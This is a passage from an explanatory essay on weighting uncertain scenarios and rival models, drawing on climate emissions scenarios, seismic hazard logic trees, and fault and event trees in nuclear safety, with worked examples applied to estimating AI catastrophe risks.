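The dispute returned over a later scenario of very high emissions, RCP8.5, and its successor, SSP5-8.5. Many researchers used them to study the effects of severe warming, and some described them as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this description was misleading because such high emissions had become increasingly unlikely. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied that total CO2 emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the scenario's. Both claims could be true, since the scenarios differ little in their early years and much more later in the century.

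A scenario can be a good test of extreme conditions but a poor forecast. If it has no probability attached, readers can't easily tell whether the author intended it as a test or a forecast.

The scenarios for the next IPCC report, expected in 2028 or 2029 according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, no longer include emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call those levels implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The US president then posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). But the committee had never given the scenario a probability, and researchers' judgment in 2026 that it is implausible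 doesn't show that testing it earlier was a mistake.

Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. They found that recent attempts to calculate them rely on subjective choices that few others in the field share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible" likelihood, but this is already a rough probability judgment. They also expect the highest and lowest scenarios, which they designed to be at the edge of plausibility, to be less likely than those in between.

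They also acknowledge that the future could fall outside their range. Their judgments of plausibility assume that climate change does no damage to the economy or society, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage. This assumption matters most for the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

Although the highest emissions have been dropped, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high scenario because the climate may respond more strongly than expected, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*. The IPCC expresses the likelihood of many such outcomes in defined terms such as "very likely", but typically for a given emissions scenario. Researchers therefore assign probabilities to the climate's response, where they have physical evidence, but not to the choices of governments and consumers.

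### Ensembles of opportunity

People may be tempted to count cases instead of judging how likely they are. In 2001 the climate scientists Jouni Räisänen and Tim Palmer calculated the fraction of 17 climate models that produced a given event, such as more than 1°C of warming by the time carbon dioxide doubles. They used this fraction as the event's probability, which gave each model equal weight.

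Tebaldi and Knutti explain that this is risky because researchers usually assemble such a collection, known as an "ensemble of opportunity", by asking for results from anyone willing to contribute. Who contributes depends on interest, funding and computing power, so the sample is neither systematic nor random. Suppose 6 of 10 models predict less rain in a region. If the team behind one of those six submits two more versions of its model that also predict less rain, the share rises from 60% to 67% (8 of 12) without any new evidence about rain.

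Something like this happened in the collection that Tebaldi and Knutti examined. Some groups submitted more than one version of a model, and one ocean model appeared twice, coupled to a different atmosphere model each time. Even separate groups borrow components and use the same observations to adjust their models, so their models may make the same mistakes. Agreement among ten such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

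The models also cover too narrow a range. Their estimates of the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide ran from about 2.0°C to 4.5°C, while most of the other studies Tebaldi and Knutti reviewed found a substantial probability of more than 4.5°C, and perhaps of 6°C or more. One reason is that modelers adjust a model until it matches past observations and rarely check whether other settings would match equally well but predict a different future. In its next assessment, the IPCC (2007) drew smooth curves through the models' results but warned against treating them as probability distributions.

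Published AI scenarios are also an ensemble of opportunity, so how often a threat appears in them doesn't show how likely it is, just as with entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The writers may have read the same books or received money from the same funders, and their scenarios probably cover less than the full range of what could happen. Climate modelers can at least compare their models with the past climate, although they have no agreed way to turn the results into weights. Nobody can check scenarios of an AI catastrophe against a comparable record.

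### Reasonable worst cases

The UK government's National Risk Register gives emergency planners one representative scenario for each of many risks. Each is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. A hospital or a power company can use the scenario to work out how many staff or generators it might need. An organisation that can cope with the scenario can probably cope with milder events of the same kind.

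The 2023 edition also places each scenario in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The band applies to the severe version of the scenario. Milder versions may be much more common, so adding up the bands wouldn't give the total probability of harm. Officials assess the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of other risks over five.

One severe case can represent its class badly if the members differ in kind as well as in size. The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had planned mainly for influenza. The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each risk. Similarly, a plan for AI-enabled cyberattacks that considers only an attack on the power grid might be adequate for every smaller attack on the grid but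 useless against one that corrupts hospital records.

### Scenario planning for AI

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. One reason is the weak record of AI forecasts. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risk, experts and forecasters with strong track records debated for months without converging on how dangerous AI is.

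The simplest method is to choose a few uncertain features of the future and combine their possible values. Convergence Analysis, for example, combines three timelines (AGI in about 5 years, in about 20 years, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. The combinations can reveal what the separate features don't. For instance, a planner might prefer AGI to arrive later if making it safe is hard, but sooner if safety is easy to achieve and the benefits are large.

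The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. In a study cited by Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues used 14 features with 47 values in total, which gave 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios that captured clusters in the forecasts. The scenarios in such a set were chosen using judgments about likelihood, even if the set has no probabilities attached. Convergence Analysis also accepts that planners will have to judge which scenarios are more likely when a strategy works in some and fails in others.

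*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three coauthors, takes the opposite approach, following a single path in detail, month by month, before splitting into two endings. It presents a best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive, while stressing that the timing is very uncertain. Even a best guess can be improbable when it is this specific. The detail is useful for checking whether a plan would work under specific conditions, but a story like this isn't meant to cover the other ways events could unfold.

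### Choosing no weights, rough bands or numbers

*Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) offers a way to decide how precise an estimate should be. An expert who can defend a full probability distribution, including its shape and its 5th and 95th percentiles, gives one. Otherwise the expert tries something less precise, first a range, then an order of magnitude, then only the direction of a change. The next level is for cases in which the arguments for an increase and a decrease are about equally good, and the last is "effective ignorance", where any argument would be too weak to take seriously. The expert has to explain the choice at each step.

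Analysts can adapt this test to threat scenarios by also asking what the decision requires:

| Choice | When the decision calls for it | When the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | Testing a plan, finding shared weaknesses, preparing responses | Arguments about likelihood are very weak or point both ways |
| Rough bands | Setting broad priorities, or comparing a risk with a threshold well outside the band | Different reasonable assumptions leave the scenario in the same band |
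| Numerical weights | Dividing a budget, setting an insurance price, or comparing a risk with a nearby threshold | The analyst can defend both the number and a range around it |

A decision may require a probability that the evidence can't support. A government has to divide its budget somehow, and refusing to estimate probabilities doesn't make the division neutral. Officials can try several sets of weights and see whether the best division changes. If it does, they should say that the choice depends on a judgment about likelihood, and whose judgment they used. Kandlikar and colleagues consider a precise number with a note of low confidence a poor solution, because readers can't tell what to do with the number.

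A single list can also mix levels of precision. Kandlikar and colleagues applied their test separately to each influence on the climate. They judged that a full distribution was reasonable for greenhouse gases, but that even the direction of the effect might be unclear for mineral dust. An AI risk analyst might put a catastrophic cyberattack at 3% and loss of control somewhere between 1% and 10%. If the two are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them happens is between 4% and 13%, and more precision about cyberattacks would barely narrow that range.

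## Weighting alternative models in a logic tree

Earthquake analysts have put weights on competing models since the 1980s, whereas climate researchers have mostly left their emissions scenarios unweighted. Engineers need to know how much shaking a dam or a nuclear plant should withstand, but strong earthquakes at any one place are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. Historical records often cover only a few centuries, while fully checking the models would take thousands of years of data (Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini, *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, 2023). Analysts usually use a logic tree, a diagram whose branches are alternative models or parameter values, each with a weight. They largely agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the weights are probabilities.

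### How a logic tree works

Earthquake analysts separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory variability is chance variation in the world, such as the timing of the next earthquake on a fault. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for instance about how long the fault is. *Assessment of Confidence Intervals for Results of Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Kulkarni, Youngs and Coppersmith, 1984) proposed using logic trees to include epistemic uncertainty in hazard calculations.

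An analyst first identifies the uncertain inputs. These usually include the source model, which describes where earthquakes start, how large they are and how often they happen, and the ground-motion model, which describes how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. The analyst draws a branch for each alternative and gives it a weight, so that the weights at every fork sum to one. A path takes one branch at each fork, and its weight is the product of its branches' weights. Each branch's weight is conditional on the earlier choices on the path being correct.

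Some forks concern a single number. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives the example of the b-value, which controls how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. With a b-value of 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A tree might have branches for 0.9, 1 and 1.1. For every 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5, a b-value of 0.9 implies about 16 of magnitude 7, more than twice the roughly 6 implied by a b-value of 1.1.

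The analyst then calculates a hazard curve for each path, which shows how many times per year, on average, shaking at the site will exceed each level of strength. For each level of shaking, the analyst multiplies the yearly rate of each possible earthquake by the probability that it would shake the site harder than that level, then adds the results for all the faults in the source model.

### A tree with four paths

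Suppose a power station stands near a fault that produces a large earthquake once every 500 years on average. One source model places the fault far from the station and has a weight of 0.6. Another places it nearby and has a weight of 0.4. There are also two ground-motion models, one that predicts weaker shaking (weight 0.7) and one that predicts stronger shaking (weight 0.3). The owner wants to know how often shaking will exceed 0.3 g, or three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity.

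On the path with the distant fault and weaker shaking, an earthquake has a 5% chance of causing shaking above 0.3 g at the station. The yearly rate of such shaking is therefore 1/500 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. On the other three paths, the chances are 10%, 20% and 50%.

| Path | Weight | Yearly rate per 10,000 | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant fault, weaker shaking | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
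| Distant fault, stronger shaking | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Nearby fault, weaker shaking | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 4 | 1.12 |
| Nearby fault, stronger shaking | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 10 | 1.20 |
| All paths | 1.00 | | 3.10 |

The mean rate is 3.1 per 10,000, or about once in 3,200 years. To find the median, the analyst starts from the lowest rate and adds up the weights until the total reaches one half. The lowest rate has a weight of 0.42, and the next brings the total to 0.60, so the median is 2. Cut-off points such as the median are called fractiles. The 84th fractile, which many earthquake studies report, is 4 in this example.

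Now suppose the analyst left out a source model in which a second, more active fault runs directly beneath the station. On this model the rate is 40 per 10,000, and it deserves a weight of 0.05. The original four paths share the other 0.95, so the new mean is:

0.95 × 3.1 + 0.05 × 40 ≈ 4.9

The mean has risen by about 60%, but the median is still 2 because the two lowest rates have a combined weight of 0.57. The 84th fractile rises from 4 to 10 because rates of 4 or less now have a combined weight of just under 0.84. If the omitted model's rate were 400 instead of 40, the mean would be about 23, but the median and 84th fractile would stay at 2 and 10.

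The omission matters more here than moderate disagreement about the original weights. If experts disagree about whether the distant fault's weight should be 0.5 or 0.7, the mean of the four-path tree ranges only from about 2.7 to 3.6.

### Whether branches can form a partition

The calculation of the mean uses a rule known as the law of total probability, where E is the event of interest and H₁, H₂ and so on are the paths:

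P(E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + …

The rule requires the paths to form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) doubted that real trees can meet this requirement and attributed most of the pitfalls in building a tree to it.

Two different values of the same parameter can't both be right, but two models may overlap in ways that are hard to see from their equations. According to Zanetti and colleagues, a tree with a few very different models is less likely to count the same idea twice than one with many models, but more likely to leave something out. Climate modelers face the same problem when several teams submit versions of one model.

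Zanetti and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "exhaustive". A tree is exhaustive in the strong sense if it contains every possible value, which is feasible for a parameter with known limits, and in the weak sense if it contains every model in the scientific literature that could plausibly apply to the site. The weak sense makes exhaustiveness achievable, but it also makes the weights conditional on the right model being in the literature, much as a share of catastrophic risk can be conditional on a listed scenario. No other weight in the tree represents the chance that this condition is false.

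Sometimes a few branches stand for a continuous range of values. Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, writes that the branches and their weights must together represent the underlying continuous distribution. The weight on a b-value of 0.9 then also covers nearby values, just as the weight on a representative scenario also covers similar scenarios.

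In *Logic Tree Branch Weights and Probabilities*, Scherbaum and Kuehn (2011) wanted analysts to treat weights as probabilities from the start. They defined a weight as a degree of belief that the model "is the one that should be used". They objected to the common shortcut of scoring each model's quality and dividing the scores by their total. The results sum to one, but that doesn't make them degrees of belief. If an analyst scores 20 ground-motion models and each gets between 3 and 5 points out of 5, every model's weight will be between about 3% and 8%, even if the analyst is almost sure which one suits the site. Changing any one score will barely move the mean, and Scherbaum and Kuehn warned that people could mistake this insensitivity for robustness.

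In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) proposed a way to avoid the doubts about partitions. Musson argued that models are never true but some are better than others, and interpreted a weight as the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Exactly one of these models must be the best, so the weights obey the rules of probability however many models the analyst has missed.

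This definition makes the weights valid probabilities, but the mean can still be wrong. Suppose the fault beneath the power station exists, so that the true rate is 40 per 10,000. The best of the four original paths is then the one with the closest rate, 10. Under Musson's definition, an analyst who gave the second fault a 5% chance but had no branch for it would add that 5% to this path's weight. The mean would be about 3.4 instead of 4.9. The law of total probability uses the rate we should expect if a path is the best of those listed, which may be very different from the path's own rate.

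Zanetti also doubts that experts can supply the precise weights that all of these definitions assume. Experts often describe a model's merits only in words, and someone else then has to choose matching numbers. Zanetti proposes that experts instead state ranges for the final hazard, with more confidence in the wider ones. An expert might be highly confident that a rate is below 10 per 10,000, but only moderately confident that it is below 4. Such statements are more modest, but an expert who has overlooked the second fault could still be highly confident in a range that excludes its rate of 40.

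### The mean or a fractile

Analysts who agree on the tree still disagree about which number to take from it. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (McGuire, Cornell and Toro, 2005) argues that anyone who needs a single number for a decision should use the mean, which is consistent with cost-benefit analysis. Suppose shaking above 0.3 g would do $1 billion of damage to the power station. The weighted average of the expected losses on the four original paths is $310,000 a year. The median rate would give $200,000, and an owner who relied on it could turn down improvements that were worth their cost.

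*Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Abrahamson and Bommer, 2005) argues for using fractiles. The owner of a dangerous facility might choose the 85th fractile to be reasonably sure that the true hazard is no higher. A branch with a small weight can dominate the mean. In the four-path tree, the path with a weight of 0.12 accounts for 39% of the mean. This effect often grows for rarer, stronger shaking. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) notes that the mean curve often lies close to the median for frequent shaking but climbs to higher fractiles, such as the 84th, for rare shaking.

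The argument for the mean is stronger when the decision depends on expected losses and the weights really are probabilities. But an incomplete tree makes both the mean and the median less reliable. The median was 2 with or without the second fault, so its stability was not evidence that the tree was complete. An unlikely but dangerous model affects the mean only if someone has put it in the tree.

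People who prefer the mean also have to decide what to average. Suppose that on every path, doubling the strength of shaking makes it four times rarer. An engineer designing for shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years could find the level at which the mean rate is once in 10,000 years, which is 0.53 g, or find the once-in-10,000-years level on each path and average those levels, which gives 0.48 g. Bommer and Scherbaum suggested that averaging the levels may be more rational, given how engineers use the results. The same choice would arise for AI risk if analysts had rival curves for financial losses. They could average the probabilities of losing more than $100 billion, or average the losses that each curve gives for a 1% probability, and the two methods would generally give different answers.

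### Treating the models as a sample

*Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, 2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood what the tree is for, and illustrates this with two boys tossing coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before each toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run.

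Now suppose someone picks a boy and a coin once, then uses that coin for every toss. We don't know which coin it is. The weighted average is still 0.54, but the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues say that earthquake hazard resembles this second game. A site has one true rate of strong shaking, which the mean of the tree almost never equals, so analysts should report the whole spread of results.

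This doesn't refute the case for the mean. If probability is a degree of confidence, 0.54 is the correct probability of heads on the next toss in both games, and someone placing a single bet needs only that number. The spread matters when there are several tosses. The chance of two heads in a row is 29% if someone picks a new coin each time, but 33% if the coin stays the same, because a coin that lands heads once is more likely to be one of Tom's. Similarly, if the nearby-fault model is correct, the risk is higher in every year of a power station's life and for every building in town.

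If the results are a sample, they must come from a larger population. Marzocchi and colleagues propose estimating this "parent distribution", a method they call ensemble modeling. In one example, they combine five source models with three ground-motion models to get 15 results for each of two Italian cities. They then fit a smooth curve with the same mean and variance as the results. They usually choose a beta distribution, which covers probabilities from 0 to 1 and has a single peak here.

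The smooth curve allows for values that no model produced. With 15 results, the true value has about a 13% chance of falling outside the range from lowest to highest. This assumes that the true value is a sixteenth draw from the same population, so it is equally likely to take any of 16 places in the ranking, two of which lie outside the range. With four results, the same reasoning gives a 40% chance.

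These percentages depend on the models being a fair sample, with weights that allow for similarities between them. But the models available for a site are those that researchers happened to build, as with the climate ensembles of opportunity. In the worked example, a beta distribution fitted to the four original paths puts a 3% chance on a rate above 10 per 10,000, which seems a sensible allowance for error. But it puts less than a one-in-a-million chance on a rate above 40, whereas an analyst who knew about the second fault would have given that rate a weight of 5%. The fitted curve covers small departures from the listed models but provides no information about a different kind of model.

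An analyst may also have to decide what a gap between the models' results means. Marzocchi and colleagues examined 7,200 results for each of two California cities, all from a single logic tree. A beta distribution fits the results for Los Angeles very well, but those for Redding form two separate clusters. The analyst should keep both clusters if the models represent the full range of possibilities, but a curve that fills the space between them may be better if modelers have only explored two extremes. The analyst can't tell which is true from the 7,200 results, because the answer depends on models that nobody has built.

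Marzocchi and colleagues see testing as the main protection against such mistakes. An "ontological error" lies outside the uncertainty an analyst has described, and data can reveal it. Suppose engineers have 50 years of records from each of 20 sites similar to the power station, 1,000 years in total, and shaking exceeded 0.3 g five times. Even the highest of the four paths implies only about one such event in 1,000 years, which gives a 0.4% chance of five or more. The engineers should suspect that something is missing from the tree. Marzocchi and colleagues recommend testing against the whole distribution, because comparing the data with the mean alone can lead people to reject reliable models.

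Updating the weights without such a test can make matters worse. Bayes' theorem only shifts weight among the models in the tree, toward those that best fit the data. After five events in 1,000 years, the weight on the highest of the four paths would rise from 0.12 to 0.96, and the mean would be just under 10 per 10,000. In the tree that includes the second fault, that fault would receive 0.96 of the weight, and the mean would be about 39 per 10,000. An analyst using the incomplete tree would be just as confident in an estimate that is too low by a factor of about four.

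### Center, body and range

A tree's results also depend on who builds it. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, teams working for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each assessed earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, the teams' median hazard curves for a given site were broadly similar, but the Livermore team allowed for much more uncertainty and got significantly higher mean curves.

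The dispute led the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to write guidelines, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1997. The committee wanted a study to represent "the center, the body, and the range of technical interpretations" that the wider technical community would reach if it did the work itself. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the extremes that experts still take seriously.

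In the committee's procedure, some scientists propose models and others evaluate them. A separate team, the technical integrator, combines the evaluations into weights and takes responsibility for the result. Zanetti explains that the experts only have to agree that the combined distribution represents them as a group, or that it represents the scientific community. They don't have to agree on one model, or even on one set of weights. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is a later version of the guidance. The regulator now refers to "technically defensible interpretations", which can include a model with few supporters if someone could justify it with evidence.

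The procedure guards against a team overlooking a known model or favoring its own. It helps less when the whole community has missed something, because experts can only defend interpretations that someone has thought of.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 studies of individual sites, nearly all of them nuclear, 14 of which followed the SSHAC guidelines. The amount of uncertainty didn't clearly depend on whether a study followed them, although studies that didn't were more varied. When analysts studied a site more than once, the uncertainty usually fell, but it rose at Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada. In a preliminary study there, the 84th fractile for one measure of shaking was only about 1.2 times the median. In a later study under the most demanding version of the guidelines, it was about 1.6 times the median, probably because that study described the uncertainty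 more thoroughly. Musson had argued that this can happen because analysts sometimes know they are uncertain but can't express it until they have more information.

Such comparisons also give analysts a rough check on their own trees. In most of the 30 studies, the level of shaking based on the mean curve was between 1.0 and 1.5 times the level based on the median curve. If doubling the shaking makes it four times rarer, as assumed earlier, this ratio is about 1.2 in the four-path tree, which is within that range even though the tree lacks the second fault. Including that fault improves the tree but raises the ratio to about 1.6, slightly outside the range. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn that analysts could anchor on earlier studies when they make these comparisons.

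### Sampling the paths of a large tree

Real trees can have far more than four paths. Ten forks with three branches each give 59,049, and the analyst would have to calculate a hazard curve for every one. For large trees, OpenQuake, a program for calculating earthquake hazard, can instead pick paths at random. According to its user guide, *Logic-trees*, calculating every path is practical only for fairly simple trees, with a few tens of paths at most.

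The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each fork, and the weights determine which branch it takes. In the four-path tree, a number below 0.6 selects the distant fault and a higher number selects the nearby one. A second number selects the ground-motion model. If the program repeats this 1,000 times, it will choose the first path about 420 times. Each of the 1,000 results counts equally, because the weights have already affected how often each path is chosen.

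With 1,000 draws, the estimated mean would typically be within about 0.1 of the tree's true mean, 3.1, and with 100,000 draws, within 0.01. But no number of draws would bring the estimate closer to 4.9, because the program can't select a branch that is missing from the tree. A narrow sampling margin of error shows only that the sample represents the tree well.

A small sample can also miss a rare branch that is in the tree. If the second fault has a branch with a weight of 0.05, 50 draws have an 8% chance of missing it. More computing power fixes that problem, but it can't add a branch that is missing from the tree. OpenQuake acknowledges that an exhaustive set of branches presumes a comprehensive knowledge that analysts can't take for granted. The program requires the weights at each fork to sum to one, but it can't check whether the branches are complete.

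### Rival models and separate threats

A logic tree could help in AI risk analysis wherever experts have rival models of the same threat. In the earlier list of four threats, the analyst gave a biological attack a 4% probability within ten years. This number might come from two views about what prevents such attacks today. If the main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, AI advice won't help attackers much, and the analyst puts the probability at 1%. If the main obstacle is knowledge, the analyst puts it at 8.5%. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 4%:

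0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8.5% = 4%

Publishing the tree is more informative than publishing the 4%, which neither model supports. The tree also shows what evidence would help. An experiment on whether novices with AI advice can carry out difficult laboratory work would shift the weights and could move the probability toward 1% or 8.5%.

The four threats resemble the separate faults in a source model, not the branches of a logic tree. An earthquake analyst adds the rates from different faults because any of them could shake the site, but averages over alternative models because only one of them can be right. Two faults sometimes rupture together, just as a cyberattack and a loss of control could both happen. An analyst who treated the four threats as branches would use their normalized weights to average their probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and would get 3% instead of the correct total of 10%.

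An incomplete list of threats can sometimes serve as a lower bound on the total risk. A risk estimate from an incomplete logic tree is not a lower bound, even when every number in the tree is sound, because adding a missing model can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose experts had overlooked a third view of biological attacks, in which the police stop nearly every attacker during preparation and the probability is 0.1%. If this view deserves a weight of 0.1, adding it lowers the mean from 4% to about 3.6%.

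When an analysis contains both threats and rival models, the analyst should add up the threats within each model before averaging across the models. The speed of AI progress, for instance, might affect all four threats at once. Suppose their probabilities add up to 16% if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow, and the two possibilities have equal weights. Either order gives 10%, but averaging each threat first would hide the two totals and the way the threats rise and fall together.

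Earthquake analysts also have the advantage of data on what their models omit. They know that they haven't mapped every fault, so they usually add a residual category of "background" earthquakes that don't belong to any known fault, and estimate their rate largely from records of past earthquakes in the region. Small earthquakes are common, and earthquakes become rarer at a fairly regular rate as magnitude increases, so the small ones provide evidence about larger ones that nobody has yet seen. The b-value measures how quickly this decline happens. AI analysts have no equivalent for estimating how many catastrophes to expect for each thousand minor incidents.

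## Finding the paths that fault trees and event trees leave out

A logic tree averages over rival models of a hazard. Event trees and fault trees work within a single model, turning a described sequence of events into a probability. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences forward. A fault tree starts with a specified failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Nuclear engineers have used both since the 1970s, and some AI risk analysts have adopted them. Both kinds of tree include only what the analyst thought of, so the total probability of harm will be too low if a route to harm is missing and too high if an obstacle is missing.

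### From a break-in to a blackout

Suppose a hacker breaks into an electricity company's office network. An analyst drawing an event tree asks what could happen next. Does the company's monitoring catch the hacker? If not, can the hacker cross into the separate network that controls the grid? If so, can staff keep the power on by operating the equipment by hand?

Say that monitoring catches 70% of intruders, that 28% of the rest reach the control network, and that staff then keep the power on half the time. The tree has four endings:

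| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches the hacker | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| The hacker never reaches the control network | 0.3 × 0.72 | 0.216 |
| The hacker reaches it, but the power stays on | 0.3 × 0.28 × 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Blackout | 0.3 × 0.28 × 0.5 | 0.042 |

The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path because each one is conditional on the earlier answers. Exactly one ending occurs, so the probabilities of the endings sum to one. If hackers break into the office network once every two years on average, blackouts of this kind happen 0.5 × 0.042 = 0.021 times a year, or about once in 48 years.

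The 28% could come from a fault tree. The failure at the top is "the hacker reaches the control network", and the analyst finds two ways this could happen. The hacker might steal a maintenance password (probability 0.5) and find remote access switched on (0.4). Or the hacker might infect a technician's laptop (0.25), which the technician then plugs into the control network (0.4).

Each route needs both of its conditions, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies. This gives 0.20 for the password and 0.10 for the laptop. Either route is enough by itself, so an OR gate joins the two. The analyst finds the probability that both routes fail and subtracts it from one:

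1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.28

Adding the two probabilities would give 0.30, which counts twice the 2% of cases in which both routes work.

### Missing routes and missing obstacles

An analyst who overlooked the laptop would put the hacker's chance of reaching the control network at 0.20 instead of 0.28. Leaving out an alternative route always lowers the estimate, because another way to succeed can only help the hacker.

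Leaving out a necessary step has the opposite effect. Suppose that causing a blackout also takes detailed knowledge of the company's equipment, which only one in four hackers who get that far have. The probability of a blackout is then about 0.01, and the tree without this step overstates it by a factor of four. Treating a useful step as necessary makes the estimate too low. For example, an analyst might assume the hacker must erase all traces of the break-in, when a hacker in a hurry could skip this.

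These calculations also assume that the conditions are independent. Suppose half of all companies are careless. Hackers can steal a password at 80% of them, and 70% leave remote access on. At careful companies the figures are 20% and 10%. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the probability that both conditions hold is now 0.29 instead of 0.20:

(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.29

A shared cause therefore makes an AND gate's result too low and can make an OR gate's result too high. If the laptop route worked only when the password route also worked, the chance that at least one works would be 0.20, not 0.28.

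The probabilities of an event tree's endings sum to one even if the tree has all of these faults. The endings cover only what can follow from one starting event, described by the questions the analyst chose to ask. A hacker who gets in through the company that supplies the control software doesn't appear anywhere in this tree.

### Leak terms

A leak term is a probability added to a model for causes that it doesn't represent. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 15% chance that the hacker can reach the control network by some route that isn't in the fault tree, and treats this as independent of the other two. The result rises from 0.28 to 0.388:

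1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.388

Blackouts now happen about once in 34 years instead of once in 48. At least one of the two known routes works in 0.28/0.388, or 72%, of the cases where the hacker gets through, so the fault tree's coverage of this failure is 0.72.

The leak also affects how effective a defense appears. If the company blocks both known routes, a fault tree without a leak puts the hacker's chance of success at zero, while one with the leak still puts it at 15%.

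An AND gate can also have a leak, which represents cases where the hacker succeeds without a step that the analyst considered necessary. For example, someone might have connected a control network to the internet by mistake, so the hacker needed no password.

The arithmetic is easy, but the 0.15 is hard to justify because it stands for routes that nobody has described. An analyst who omits this leak term still has a number to justify, because omitting it gives the same answer as setting it to zero.

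### Completeness in nuclear safety

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, combined the two kinds of tree on a large scale, using event trees to describe accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

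In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but not the numbers. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and believed that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. Its reasons included poor data and the difficulty of accounting for failures with a common cause. The reviewers also pointed out that nobody can prove mathematically that a tree is complete. Analysts can at best give good reasons to think that what they left out contributes little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

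Two accidents from those years show what fault trees and event trees can leave out. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled many safety systems at once, a combination that would look almost impossible if their separate failure rates were multiplied. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small losses of coolant as a major danger, so its broad category covered the accident. But analysts at the time rarely modeled operators who make things worse. Whether Three Mile Island counts as a success or a failure for the study depends on whether its entries stand for classes of accidents or for detailed sequences.

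The NRC's current guidance treats incompleteness as a distinct kind of uncertainty, separate from uncertainty about parameter values and about which model is right (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*). PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for this kind of analysis. An earlier NRC draft distinguished phenomena that nobody has recognized from factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for including.

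Analysts can often deal with an omission they know about. They may be able to screen it out by argument, as with tsunamis at an inland plant. If that doesn't work, they can try a bounding calculation, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Suppose a large aircraft would hit the plant at most once in 10 million years. Even if every crash damaged the core, crashes would account for only a thousandth of a limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years, so the analysts can leave them out. When an omission is too important to dismiss, the plant's operator can, under the guidance of Drouin and colleagues, improve the model, ask permission for something more modest, or add compensating safeguards.

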